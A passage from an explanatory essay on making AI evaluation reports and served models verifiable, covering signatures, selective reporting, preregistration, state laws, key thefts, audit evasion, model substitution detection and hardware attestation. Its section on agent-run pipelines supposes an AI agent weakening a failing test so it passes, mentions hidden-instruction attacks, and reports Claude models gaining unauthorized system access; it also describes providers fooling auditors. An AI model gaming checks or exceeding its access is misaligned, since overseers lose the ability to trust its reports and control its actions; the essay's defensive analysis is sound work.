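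A signature on the leaderboard page would have changed nothing, because 1417 was the genuine score of a model Meta had submitted. The signer's identity wouldn't have helped, since both versions came from Meta, and the model name wouldn't have helped because it was already on the page.

If Meta had made the experimental version by further training, anyone with the downloaded files could have hashed them and seen that they didn't match the weights digest beside the score. If Meta had instead used the released weights with special instructions, the weights digests would have matched, and only the system-prompt field would have differed.

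A mismatch wouldn't have shown how much the two versions differed, because a harmless correction to one number changes a digest as completely as retraining does. People needed the published comparisons and a separate test of the released version to judge the difference. If Meta ran the model on its own servers, LMArena could only have repeated the digest Meta supplied.

### Signing only the good results

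Meta had also tried many other versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard before Llama 4's release, and 43 including the leaderboard for models that handle images. LMArena let a few companies test variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and submitted private variants for the study.

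Choosing the best score inflates it even when the variants are equally good, because every measured score includes some luck. If $\hat\beta_k$ is the measured score of variant $k$ and there are $N \ge 2$ variants,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat\beta_1, \ldots, \hat\beta_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k].$$

Singh and colleagues tested this by secretly entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error, but a company allowed to discard the lower score would still have gained 17 points. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097. They also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 variants in another.

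Aldermoor could do the same with its safety test. If the model refuses each request with probability 0.97, the number of refusals in a run of 1,000 has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.97 \times 0.03} \approx 5.4.$$

The best of 20 runs will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, at 980 refusals. If Aldermoor signed only that run, it would report 20 failures instead of 30 without improving the model. Every field in the record would be accurate, including "one attempt per request", which doesn't count the other 19 runs. Aldermoor could gain more by also choosing among checkpoints, test sets and grading methods.

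LMArena can prevent this on its own leaderboard because it sees every submission. Singh and colleagues recommend that it permanently publish all scores, including those of private variants, and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. But nobody outside Aldermoor sees the tests it runs on its own computers.

### Registering tests in advance

Drug companies have a similar incentive to publish only favourable trials, and most countries now require them to register their methods before a trial starts. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose advance registration for AI evaluations too. They complain that the reports of the largest developers say very little about why they chose particular tests or whether they ran others. With signed envelopes, registration could work as follows:

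1. Tarnwick writes a plan that specifies the weights, test set, settings, scoring method and number of runs.
2. It signs the plan and records it in a transparency log, which fixes the date.
3. It runs the tests.
4. It signs a report that includes the plan's digest and explains any departure from the plan.
5. Readers compare the report with the plan and search the log for plans that never led to a report.

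*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a funding agency that scores applications with a model. The agency signs and logs the digests of the approved model, scoring rules and prompt before it evaluates any applications, so it can't change them later without detection.

The log shows that a plan existed by a certain date, but not that the tests had yet to be run. Aldermoor could run 20 tests privately and then register a plan for the one that went well. Carro and colleagues think public registration discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, which would then no longer match the finished test. It is safer to withhold the model from the tester until the plan is in the log. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation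 and Science, a group of government bodies, describes preregistration in this order, with the plan approved before the evaluator starts setting up the model. This works for Tarnwick if Aldermoor hasn't yet released the weights. For Aldermoor's own tests, an outside party would have to hold back the test set instead.

Carro and colleagues allow secret plans, and a developer may have good reason not to reveal an unreleased model. But if the log contains only a digest, readers can't tell whether it belongs to an abandoned test of Aldermoor's model or to something unrelated. Each entry should at least name the developer and carry a serial number. If Aldermoor publishes a report on plan 20 alone, readers will know to ask about the 19 earlier plans.

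A vague plan leaves Aldermoor free to pick a flattering analysis later. *Safety Under Scaffolding* identifies 29 analytic choices to register in advance. Some useful tests can't be planned, such as when a tester investigates a strange answer. Registration allows such work, but the report should mark it as unplanned.

Registration also takes effort. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites research in which scientists said it made projects longer and more stressful but recommended it overall. AI conferences and journals don't require it, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls it "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting checklist, includes an item on whether the people who built a test published or timestamped its design beforehand.

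An easier partial remedy is to add a field for the total number of runs and configurations tried, which *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask about. Aldermoor could still enter a false number, but it would then have signed a lie, whereas leaving 19 runs out of a report without this field is only an omission.

### Formats that exist, and who uses them

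The in-toto framework, which supplies the middle layer of OMS signatures, already has a statement type for test results. According to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, the type has fields for the overall result, the configuration, a web address, and lists of the tests that passed, failed or gave a warning. Tarnwick could name the weights manifest as the subject, put the test set and software under configuration, and list the 30 failures. The type has no dedicated fields for the sampling settings, the number of attempts or the transcripts, but in-toto invites proposals for new types, so someone could propose one for model evaluations.

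A few tools already sign test runs. Akka's *Signed evidence* documents a product that attacks an AI system with test prompts and puts the record in a DSSE envelope. The record is much fuller than the in-toto type because it includes the outcome of every attempt and the versions of the dataset and grading rules. It identifies the tested system by a build identifier and model name, but its listed fields don't include a weights digest. insidellms' *Verifiable Evaluation* describes a tool that signs evaluation runs through Sigstore.

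*Laminator* (2024) uses hardware attestation to put the accuracy score and the digests of the model and test set under one signature. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes that researchers sign their results together with digests of the code and settings and a record of processor and memory use. A reader could then notice, for example, that an experiment reported as very large had used little processor time or memory. The dataset would stay on the researcher's computer.

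Developers can also report results in an AI bill of materials, a list of a system's components. One common format, CycloneDX, includes a model card with fields for performance figures. Sharif objects that CycloneDX and the competing format SPDX record where a model came from without any cryptographic verification. Even if a publisher signs the whole file, nothing links the figures to a particular set of transcripts.

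No AI laboratory, outside evaluator or government institute appears to sign its evaluation reports in any of these ways. The International Network tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the revision of the test code and all the settings, and to keep complete logs. This list covers most of the fields in Tarnwick's record but doesn't include a signature. Even apart from signing, consistent ways of making evaluations valid and reproducible are "only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

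### What the law requires

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. These reporting rules do not require a digital signature or a digest of the tested weights.

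New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's law starts on the same day and goes further. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance annually. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit checks whether the company follows the rules, so it needn't produce a test result for a particular set of weights.

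Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the Illinois law closely follows the structure of California's and New York's. It lists audits and stronger whistleblower rules among the Illinois additions, but not signatures, so a digital-signature requirement in either the New York or the Illinois law would be surprising. A separate California bill on AI auditors, in the version analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would require a statement "signed and dated by each auditor" that the audit took place, but a handwritten signature would probably be enough.

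California and Illinois let developers redact parts of what they publish, for example to protect trade secrets. California requires them to keep the full text for five years. Illinois requires them to keep each full audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see these reports. If a court obtained Aldermoor's copy years later, it would need to know that nobody had rewritten the redacted passages. Aldermoor could let the court check this by publishing a signed list of salted digests, one for each paragraph of the full report, on the day it releases the redacted version.

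## When the key holder cannot be trusted

Signed digests would let a court check whether anyone had rewritten Aldermoor's full report, but not whether the original was accurate. No signature scheme can verify accuracy, and the formal definition of signature security does not cover it.

The definition describes a game. An attacker gets the public key and may have the key holder sign any messages he likes, $m_1, \ldots, m_q$, choosing each one after he has seen the earlier signatures. He wins if he can then produce a valid signature $s^*$ on some other message $m^*$. A scheme is secure, or "existentially unforgeable under chosen-message attack", if every attacker with a feasible amount of computing has a negligible chance of winning:

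$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, H(m^*), s^*) = \text{valid} \ \text{ and } \ m^* \notin \{m_1, \ldots, m_q\}\right] \approx 0.$$

The second condition excludes everything the key holder signed, so a false statement that Aldermoor signs is not a forgery.

A reader who concludes from a valid signature that the statement is true is therefore assuming that the named party alone controls the key, knows what it is signing and is honest. This is usually reasonable for email, because two colleagues who sign their messages both want them to arrive intact and are worried about a stranger tampering with them in transit. But the reader of an evaluation report is often checking up on the sender. Aldermoor ran the test, holds the key and wants customers and regulators to believe the result.

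### Stolen keys and a deceived authority

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Somebody used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The victims' browsers followed the chain up to a root they trusted and showed the usual padlock. The fraud was discovered because Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. Browser makers removed DigiNotar's root, and within a month the company was bankrupt.

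In early 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ published data stolen from NVIDIA, including two code-signing certificates and their private keys. Malware signed with these keys appeared within days, and its signatures named NVIDIA as the signer. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers because Microsoft had made an exception for older certificates to keep old hardware working.

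A stolen key can also work on systems it was never meant for. In 2023 a China-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to sign login tokens and read email at some two dozen organisations, including the US State Department. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software for checking signatures made business and government mail servers accept it too. State Department staff noticed unusual entries in an access log that Microsoft supplied at the time only to customers on its more expensive plans. A US government review in 2024 found that Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key.

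In each case the verifier saw a valid signature and the expected name, and the warning came from another source. For Aldermoor's weights, a transparency log could provide that warning, as long as downloaders reject signatures that aren't in the log.

### A safe key and a corrupted build

Hackers working for Russian intelligence broke into the computers that SolarWinds used to build Orion, its network-management software, and left a program there. When a build started, the program replaced a source file with a version containing a back door, then restored the original after the compiler finished. SolarWinds signed the result as usual, with a key the hackers had not stolen. Nearly 18,000 customers installed it in 2020 before FireEye, a security company investigating a break-in on its own network, found the back door that December.

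Customers who checked the signature on the compromised SolarWinds release saw the right company, the right key and a plausible date. A signing log would have shown nothing unusual either, because SolarWinds had intended to sign a release that day. Developers who reread their source code would have found it clean. An independent rebuild would have revealed the change, but repeating a training run to perform the same check on a model is impractical.

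Aldermoor is exposed in the same way between its last safety test and the moment its pipeline hashes the weights. An attacker who swaps the checkpoint in that interval gets Aldermoor's signature on his own model. The company can reduce this risk by hashing the checkpoint before testing starts and refusing to sign any release with a different digest. That wouldn't help if the attacker had tampered with the training.

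### A camera that signed someone else's picture

A signed statement can be false even when the key is safe and the software is genuine. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released firmware for its Z6III camera, which signs its photographs with C2PA credentials, the format described earlier for media files. The firmware came with an authenticity service that "increases the credibility of images", but Nikon confirmed a fault eight days later.

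Adam Horshack, who discovered the vulnerability, saved a picture to a memory card using a Nikon Z6III that had no signing certificate. He moved the card to a Z6III that had a certificate and chose the multiple-exposure mode, which merges two frames. He picked the unsigned picture as the first frame and took the second with the lens cap on. The overlay setting he used keeps the brighter of each pair of pixels, so a black frame leaves the other picture unchanged. The camera signed the result, and it passed the public checking tool run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025). Horshack later converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane into Nikon's raw format, and the camera signed that too.

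Anyone who checked the pug picture saw a valid signature and a genuine Nikon certificate. Nikon suspended the service, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) points out that this only stopped new users from installing certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Revocation also casts doubt on the honest photographs signed in those eight days. It works only if the checker looks up whether a certificate has been revoked, and heise online's *Photo news* notes that other checking sites went on accepting the false images.

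An honest evaluator could make the same kind of mistake. Tarnwick's test software might hash the weights in one folder and then load a model from another. The signed record would then name weights that Tarnwick had never tested.

### What hardware and extra signers prevent

The standard defence against theft is a hardware security module, a device that generates the private key and never releases it. A program sends the device a digest and gets a signature back. Since June 2023, industry rules have required publishers to keep the keys for public code-signing certificates in such hardware. If NVIDIA had kept its old keys this way, Lapsus$ could not have copied them.

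A hardware security module prevents a key from being copied, but it signs whatever an authorised program sends it. DigiNotar kept its keys in such modules, and the intruder used them in place. A module would not have prevented the SolarWinds back door from being signed either. It does limit how long the damage lasts, because an intruder who can use a key but not copy it can no longer sign once the owner removes their access.

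A company can also require several people to approve each signature. One way is to have each of them sign separately and make recipients insist on, say, three valid signatures from a list of five, a rule that DSSE supports. Another is to split a single key. For a key $k$ that any two of three people can use, the company picks a random number $a$ and hands out points on a line:

$$f(x) = k + ax \pmod p, \qquad \text{shares } f(1),\ f(2),\ f(3).$$

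One point reveals nothing about $k$, but two points fix the line, so the first two people can recover the key as $k = 2f(1) - f(2)$. Threshold signature schemes build on this idea but let the holders compute a signature together without anyone assembling $k$. The result looks like an ordinary signature, so recipients need no new software, but they also can't see who took part. Separate signatures are therefore better for an evaluation report, because an investigator may later want to know who approved it.

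The gain in security can be large. Suppose there's a 1% chance each year that an attacker gains control of any one person's share, and that three of five people must sign. If the five risks are independent, the chance that he controls at least three shares is about

$$\binom{5}{3} \times 0.01^3 = 0.00001,$$

or one in 100,000, compared with one in 100 for a single signer. Separation of duties applies the same reasoning to jobs. If one employee runs the tests, another approves the report and a third administers the signing device, a lone insider can't invent a result and publish it under the company's name.

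All of this assumes that the signers know what they are approving. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve a transfer with hardware keys. The thieves had altered the web page where the signers read the transaction, so that it displayed a routine transfer while the devices signed a different instruction. A manager at Aldermoor who approves a 32-byte digest on a screen could be deceived in a similar way unless she has computed the digest herself.

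The calculation also fails when the signers have a common reason to approve something false. If Aldermoor's chief executive tells five officers that a misleading report must go out, their decisions are no longer independent. If all five signatures are required, one officer's refusal would stop the report, but the chief executive can replace that officer.

| What goes wrong | Key in hardware | Several signers in the company | A signer outside the company |
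|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the key | Prevents it | The thief needs several keys | The thief needs the outsider's key too |
| An intruder uses the signing system | Ends when he loses access | Helps if the others check the request | Helps if the outsider checks it |
| An attacker corrupts the build | No help | Helps if someone compares digests or rebuilds | The same |
| One employee invents a result | No help | Prevents it if colleagues check | Prevents it if the outsider repeats the test |
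| The company decides to deceive | No help | Little help | Helps only if the outsider can test the claim |

### Serving a different model

A dishonest company's signed messages look the same to a verifier as an honest company's. Aldermoor could sign a report with a false number of refusals. It could also sign a true report and then serve a different model, while its answer records still contain the digest of the model it tested. Researchers have studied whether an outsider with only API access could detect such a substitution.

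Asking a model to identify itself doesn't work. Cai and colleagues found that models could often name their family but correctly stated their size or degree of quantization less than 5% of the time, and a provider's hidden instructions can change even the family name a model gives. The team also trained classifiers to recognise a model from its writing. Earlier work had reported about 98% accuracy at distinguishing unrelated models, but accuracy fell to around 50%, no better than chance, when the team compared models with quantized copies of themselves. Test scores were little more useful. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit copy 77.84%.

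Larger swaps are easier to detect. In the audit of resellers mentioned at the start, Zhang and colleagues found that "GPT-5" from two of the three resellers answered more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. To measure their error rate, they built six endpoints, three that served the model they claimed to and three that secretly served something else. Their fingerprint test wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. A second method, model equality testing, which compares the overall distribution of answers with that of the genuine model, missed nearly 19% of the substitutions.

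They also found that one reseller's GPT-4o-mini resembled the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The two models score 44.61% and 42.93% on difficult science questions, but 14.44% and 3.33% on competition mathematics. A customer who never asked hard mathematical questions could use the cheaper model for months without noticing.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through one account. The researchers asked each model 55 questions five times and trained a classifier on features such as the number of reasoning steps, the length of the answer and whether it was correct. The classifier recognised 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service. Of the gateways that offered GPT-5, one matched that figure and eight scored lower, from 95% down to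 13%. A score of 13% is hard to explain unless the gateway substituted another model, but a moderately low score could have an innocent cause, such as extra instructions from the gateway. The figures also apply only to the time of testing, since a gateway can change its routing the next day.

### When only some answers come from the cheaper model

A provider trying to avoid detection would substitute another model only some of the time. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantized model into those from the original and ran model equality testing on the mixture. When the quantized model supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, which is also how often it flags honest providers.

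Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, did better with a method that examines each answer separately. The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model. She runs each answer from the API through it and, for every token (a word or piece of a word), calculates the surprisal $s_t$, which is high when the model considers that token unlikely. She subtracts the surprisal $H_t$ that she would expect on average at that point, adds up the differences and divides by their expected spread:

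$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Answers from the advertised model usually score near zero. Answers from another model tend to contain tokens that the advertised model would rarely choose, so they score higher. Honest providers differ in temperature and other settings, which shifts all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature that brings the total score closest to zero. She then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than honest settings would explain.

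Mei and colleagues tested this on 26 endpoints that they had reason to consider honest, and none triggered a false alarm in more than 6.9% of audits. The next table gives the share of audits that detected a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 ordinary requests.

| Substitute | 5% of answers | 10% of answers | 25% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
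| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from a third party | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row is the most worrying for safety, because a developer that kept serving the previous release under the new name would be almost impossible to detect this way, and the new safety report doesn't cover that release. The method would also miss low rates of substitution. If Aldermoor sent 1% of requests to a smaller model, an audit of 200 requests would contain about two answers from that model, but the study's thresholds required at least six unusual answers to raise an alarm. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this partial substitution "dilution" and notes that auditors using existing methods can't tell beforehand how many requests they would need to detect it.

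Still, an audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took at most about eight minutes on one graphics processor. The method also outperformed an earlier one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which ranks each answer among others that the auditor generates herself. In Mei and colleagues' comparison, neither that earlier method nor model equality testing detected 10% substitution with 200 short requests. However, they had adapted both methods to tolerate the same range of honest settings, which made them less sensitive than their designers intended.

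Each of these tests needs a genuine reference for comparison. Zhang and colleagues and the gateway study used the developer's official API as that reference, so they couldn't have caught a developer substituting models in its own service. Aldermoor's customers could use the published weights, if they could afford hardware that can run a 400-billion-parameter model. Outsiders have no such reference for a model whose weights are secret, so they must rely on either the developer's word or technical proof of which model ran.

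### Showing the auditor something else

A provider that recognises an audit can behave well until the audit ends. Cai and colleagues describe a simple version, in which the provider keeps a list of well-known test questions and sends those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the established term "fairwashing" for showing auditors an unbiased model while giving users a biased one.

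Something similar has happened outside AI evaluation. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters investigation, which found that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. Meta ran the same searches and deleted what it found, so the regulators saw fewer scams than users were likely to meet.

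Godinot and colleagues calculated how little a provider has to change. Suppose an auditor tests a model that approves or rejects loan applications, using 200 applicants from each of two groups, and the gap between the approval rates is one percentage point over the permitted limit. Changing one answer moves a group's rate by 1/200, or half a point, so two false answers out of 400 are enough to pass. The auditor might secretly include $k$ applications whose outcomes she already knows because she submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the provider changes $m$ of its $n$ answers and can't tell which ones she knows, her chance of catching it is

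$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)^k.$$

With 20 known outcomes and two changed answers, that is less than 10%. Godinot and colleagues propose that the provider answer a much larger set of questions without learning which ones the auditor will read. The provider then has to falsify far more answers to be sure of passing, and each false answer could contradict something it told an ordinary user. The protocol needs a regulator with the power to impose it, and they developed it for yes-or-no decisions, which are easier to compare than free text.

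Tarnwick has none of this protection if it tests Aldermoor's model through an account in its own name. Aldermoor could give that account a more cautious model than its customers get, and Tarnwick would then sign an accurate record of that model's 970 refusals. Both companies' signatures would be valid, and only Aldermoor would know that the record was misleading. Testing through anonymous accounts would make the switch harder, although Aldermoor might still recognise the questions.

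### When a signed lie is a risk to the liar

The best answer to these objections is that a signature makes lying riskier. If an employee has the original test log showing 700 refusals where the signed report claims 970, she can give both to a regulator. The company would have to explain the difference, and it couldn't claim that the report was a forgery or an early draft.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes that large developers publish a safety framework and certify that they follow it, and that the law explicitly forbid them to lie about their compliance. Anthropic reasons that a clear violation would trigger existing whistleblower protections. A digital signature would help enforce such a ban, or the one already in California's SB 53, by proving which statement the company made.

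How much this deters depends on the chance of discovery. Let $g$ be what the company gains from a false statement, $L$ what it loses if someone exposes it, $p_d$ the chance that someone discovers the falsehood and $p_e$ the chance that they can then prove the company said it. A company that cares only about money will lie if

$$g > p_d \, p_e \, L.$$

A signature can push $p_e$ close to 1 but doesn't raise $p_d$. Suppose a better safety result brings Aldermoor an extra $20 million in sales. A fine of $1 million, the maximum for a first violation under the New York and Illinois laws, wouldn't deter it from lying even if discovery were certain. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost it $500 million, lying loses money on average once the chance of discovery is above 4%.

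Some false claims are likely to be exposed. Aldermoor publishes its weights, so anyone with enough hardware and a similar set of dangerous requests can repeat the test without the API's filters. A sceptic who sent 100 requests would expect about 97 refusals if the report were true and 70 if the real rate were 70%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. It is also risky to sign claims that many employees know to be false or that investigators would examine after an accident.

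For other false claims, the chance of detection is close to zero. Nobody outside Aldermoor can detect that 1% of requests go to a smaller model, and inside the company only a handful of engineers might know. If Aldermoor signs a statement that it trained on no pirated books and then deletes the records, there may be no evidence left. A company can also pass an audit by guessing what the auditor expects. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* proves that if a platform knows which models an auditor would consider plausible, and at least one of them is fair, it can always present answers that look both fair and honest.

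Liability for signing false results can also push companies to mislead people with true ones. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) points out that fabricating results risks severe penalties, whereas a developer can train many models, present the one with the most flattering results and call this "model search". An auditor who retrained that model from the same code and data would get a consistent result and learn nothing about the other models. A registered plan would help here, as it does with selective reporting.

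Signatures deter false claims best when the claim is specific and outsiders can check it, or when employees who know the truth can report it safely. Developers who want customers to believe their other claims need to make false ones more likely to be discovered. Doing so may also benefit the developers, since *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that proof of which model is running would protect them against tampering by insiders.

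### When an AI agent runs the pipeline

Under laws against false statements, liability usually depends on what somebody knew, which is harder to establish when no person wrote the code that produced the signature. Claude wrote over 90% of the code added at Anthropic in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), published that October, gives the same share in its headline. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude also leads about a quarter of the work of building Anthropic's next models.

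Neither figure measures how often an AI system can use a signing key, and no developer has published that number. But a signing pipeline is code that people or AI agents have to maintain. At Aldermoor, for example, one agent might edit the release script, a second might review the edit, and a third might repair a failing test. The pipeline would then request its ten-minute certificate and sign the weights. The certificate would name Aldermoor's pipeline, just as it would if an engineer had done all the work.

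The last human decision may have been a rule that a manager set months earlier, such as "sign every release that passes the checks". The signature then records her intention to trust the checks, which an agent may since have rewritten. If the third agent made the failing test pass by weakening it, the signed report could be false without any employee knowing. Aldermoor chose to delegate the work and should answer for the result. However, if a prosecutor had to prove a deliberate lie, the case might fail because nobody had told one.

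An agent can also go wrong because an attacker has hidden instructions in a file it reads, or because it pursues its task by means nobody approved. Anthropic has reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. An agent that can gain such access might reach a system that can sign, although these incidents did not involve signing.

An agent with permission to call the hardware module is a key holder, even though it never sees the key. Requiring two agents to approve adds less security than it appears to. If both run on the same model, a document that deceives one will probably deceive the other, so the calculation that gave odds of one in 100,000 no longer applies. Using models from two different companies would be better, though the same document could still deceive both.

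Aldermoor signs a set of weights or an evaluation report perhaps a few times a month, so a person can reasonably approve each one. She should do this on a device that the agents can't control, after comparing the digest of the release with that of the tested checkpoint. No one can do the same for a billion chat answers a day, so the envelope should show whether a person approved its contents. With the commitment-type attribute in CMS, Aldermoor could let its automated pipeline sign as "proof of origin" and reserve "proof of approval" for a key that only a named person can operate. If a report turned out to be false, an investigator would at least know who approved it and could ask her what she had checked.

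## Proving which model ran

Aldermoor itself fills in the weights digest in its answer records, and the tests in the last section would miss a model substitution if it happened rarely enough. A customer who wants more than the company's word needs evidence about the computation, which can come from a chip, from someone who reruns the model, or from a mathematical proof.

| | Hardware attestation | Recomputation | Zero-knowledge proof |
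|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker needs | The chip's signed report and the digest of the approved software | The weights and enough GPUs to run them | A commitment to the weights, the prompt, the answer and the proof |
| What a pass shows | A certified chip loaded this software, which loads these weights | The answer is close to what these weights produce | These weights give this output under fixed rules of arithmetic |
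| Extra cost | A few per cent | At most about one more run for each answer checked | Tens of times the GPU time for each answer proved |
| Whom the customer still trusts | The chip maker, and anyone who can touch the machine | Whoever runs the model again | Whoever wrote and checked the proof software |

### A report signed by the chip

In hardware attestation, a server's processor signs a statement about the software it has loaded. When the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it and mixes the digest into a register inside the chip. Software can add to this register but can't set it to a value of its choice:

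$$r_i = H(r_{i-1} \,\|\, H(\text{software}_i)).$$

The final value depends on every piece of software and the order in which the pieces started, so an altered driver changes the value. Engineers call this measured boot. The chip also contains a private key that never leaves it, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key.

Aldermoor could use attestation for its API as follows:

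1. It publishes the source code of its serving program, so that outsiders can build the program and work out which register value to expect. The code includes the digest of the weights manifest.
2. The program starts in a protected area of memory that other software on the machine can't read. It hashes the weights as it loads them and stops if they don't match the manifest.
3. It generates a key pair for signing answers.
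4. The customer's software sends a nonce. The chip signs a report containing the nonce, the register value and a digest of the program's public key.
5. The customer's software follows the certificate chain to the manufacturer's root, compares the register value with the expected one, and then accepts answers signed with the program's key.

The chip's report is another signed envelope, in which the chip holds the key and its manufacturer acts as certificate authority. A valid report shows which program the chip loaded, but someone still has to read the program to know what it does. If the published code forwarded one request in a hundred to another server, the report would still be valid. The GPUs need to supply reports too, because they hold the weights. Aldermoor's 800 GB of weights would need more than ten GPUs with 80 GB each.

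Attestation adds little computing time. Zhu and colleagues tested NVIDIA's H100 GPU in 2024 and found a slowdown below 7% for most language-model requests and close to zero for large models. Companies have started to sell products that use attestation. In February 2026 the American firm Tinfoil introduced Modelwrap, which combines secure hardware with a commitment to the weights. The Weight Custody Manifest, which appeared in September, is a newer attempt to connect attestation with particular weights. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than reports from real chips.

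The main weakness of hardware attestation is physical access. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret attestation keys from up-to-date Intel machines, which would let an attacker sign reports about software that never ran. They also showed that the attack undermines attestation on NVIDIA GPUs. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against someone who can open the server's case.

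Attestation therefore works well against a remote intruder but much less well against the company that owns the servers. Aldermoor could make its reports more convincing by renting machines in another company's data centre, since it would need that company's help to attach anything to the machines. Customers would still have to trust the chip maker, which could certify a false key if it wanted to or if a government forced it.

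### Running the model again

A checker with the weights can repeat the calculation. Aldermoor publishes its weights, so any outsider with enough hardware could do this, but a company with secret weights would have to give a copy to an auditor. The auditor could then sign her findings, and everyone else would have to trust her.

If the checker ran the same prompt and compared the texts word for word, she would accuse honest providers. Rounding is again the cause, this time because it makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, $1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004$ is 1.00 if the computer adds from the left, because each small number disappears in the rounding, but 1.01 if it adds the two small numbers first. A GPU divides long sums among many threads, and how it divides them depends on the chip, the software and the number of other requests it is processing.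 When two words have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the service picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

One remedy is to make the arithmetic repeatable. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab released GPU routines whose results don't depend on how many requests run together. Estimates of the slowdown range from about 5% to 20%. The checker still needs compatible hardware and software.

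The other remedy is to tolerate small differences. The checker feeds the provider's answer into the model, rather than generating a new one, and looks at the numbers the model computes at each position. This is also faster, because a model can read a known text in one pass but has to write a new one token by token. The surprisal test in the last section works this way using only the text, but a provider that cooperates can supply much stronger evidence.

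*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider record a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers:

1. For every 32 tokens, the provider picks out the largest of the numbers that the model's last layer produces.
2. It encodes them as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. Storing all the numbers for Llama-3.1-8B would take 262 KB.
3. The checker runs the finished text through the model, computes the same numbers and compares them with the fingerprint, allowing for rounding.

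In their tests, the fingerprint detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, even when the provider and checker used different GPUs. A 320-token answer needs a fingerprint of about 2.6 KB, which Aldermoor could add to its signed record.

A provider can still cheat by generating the answer with a small model and then running the finished text once through the large model to get the fingerprint. The fingerprint is genuine, but the provider has skipped the slow step of generating the text with the large model. To detect this, the checker has to confirm that the large model would have produced those words.

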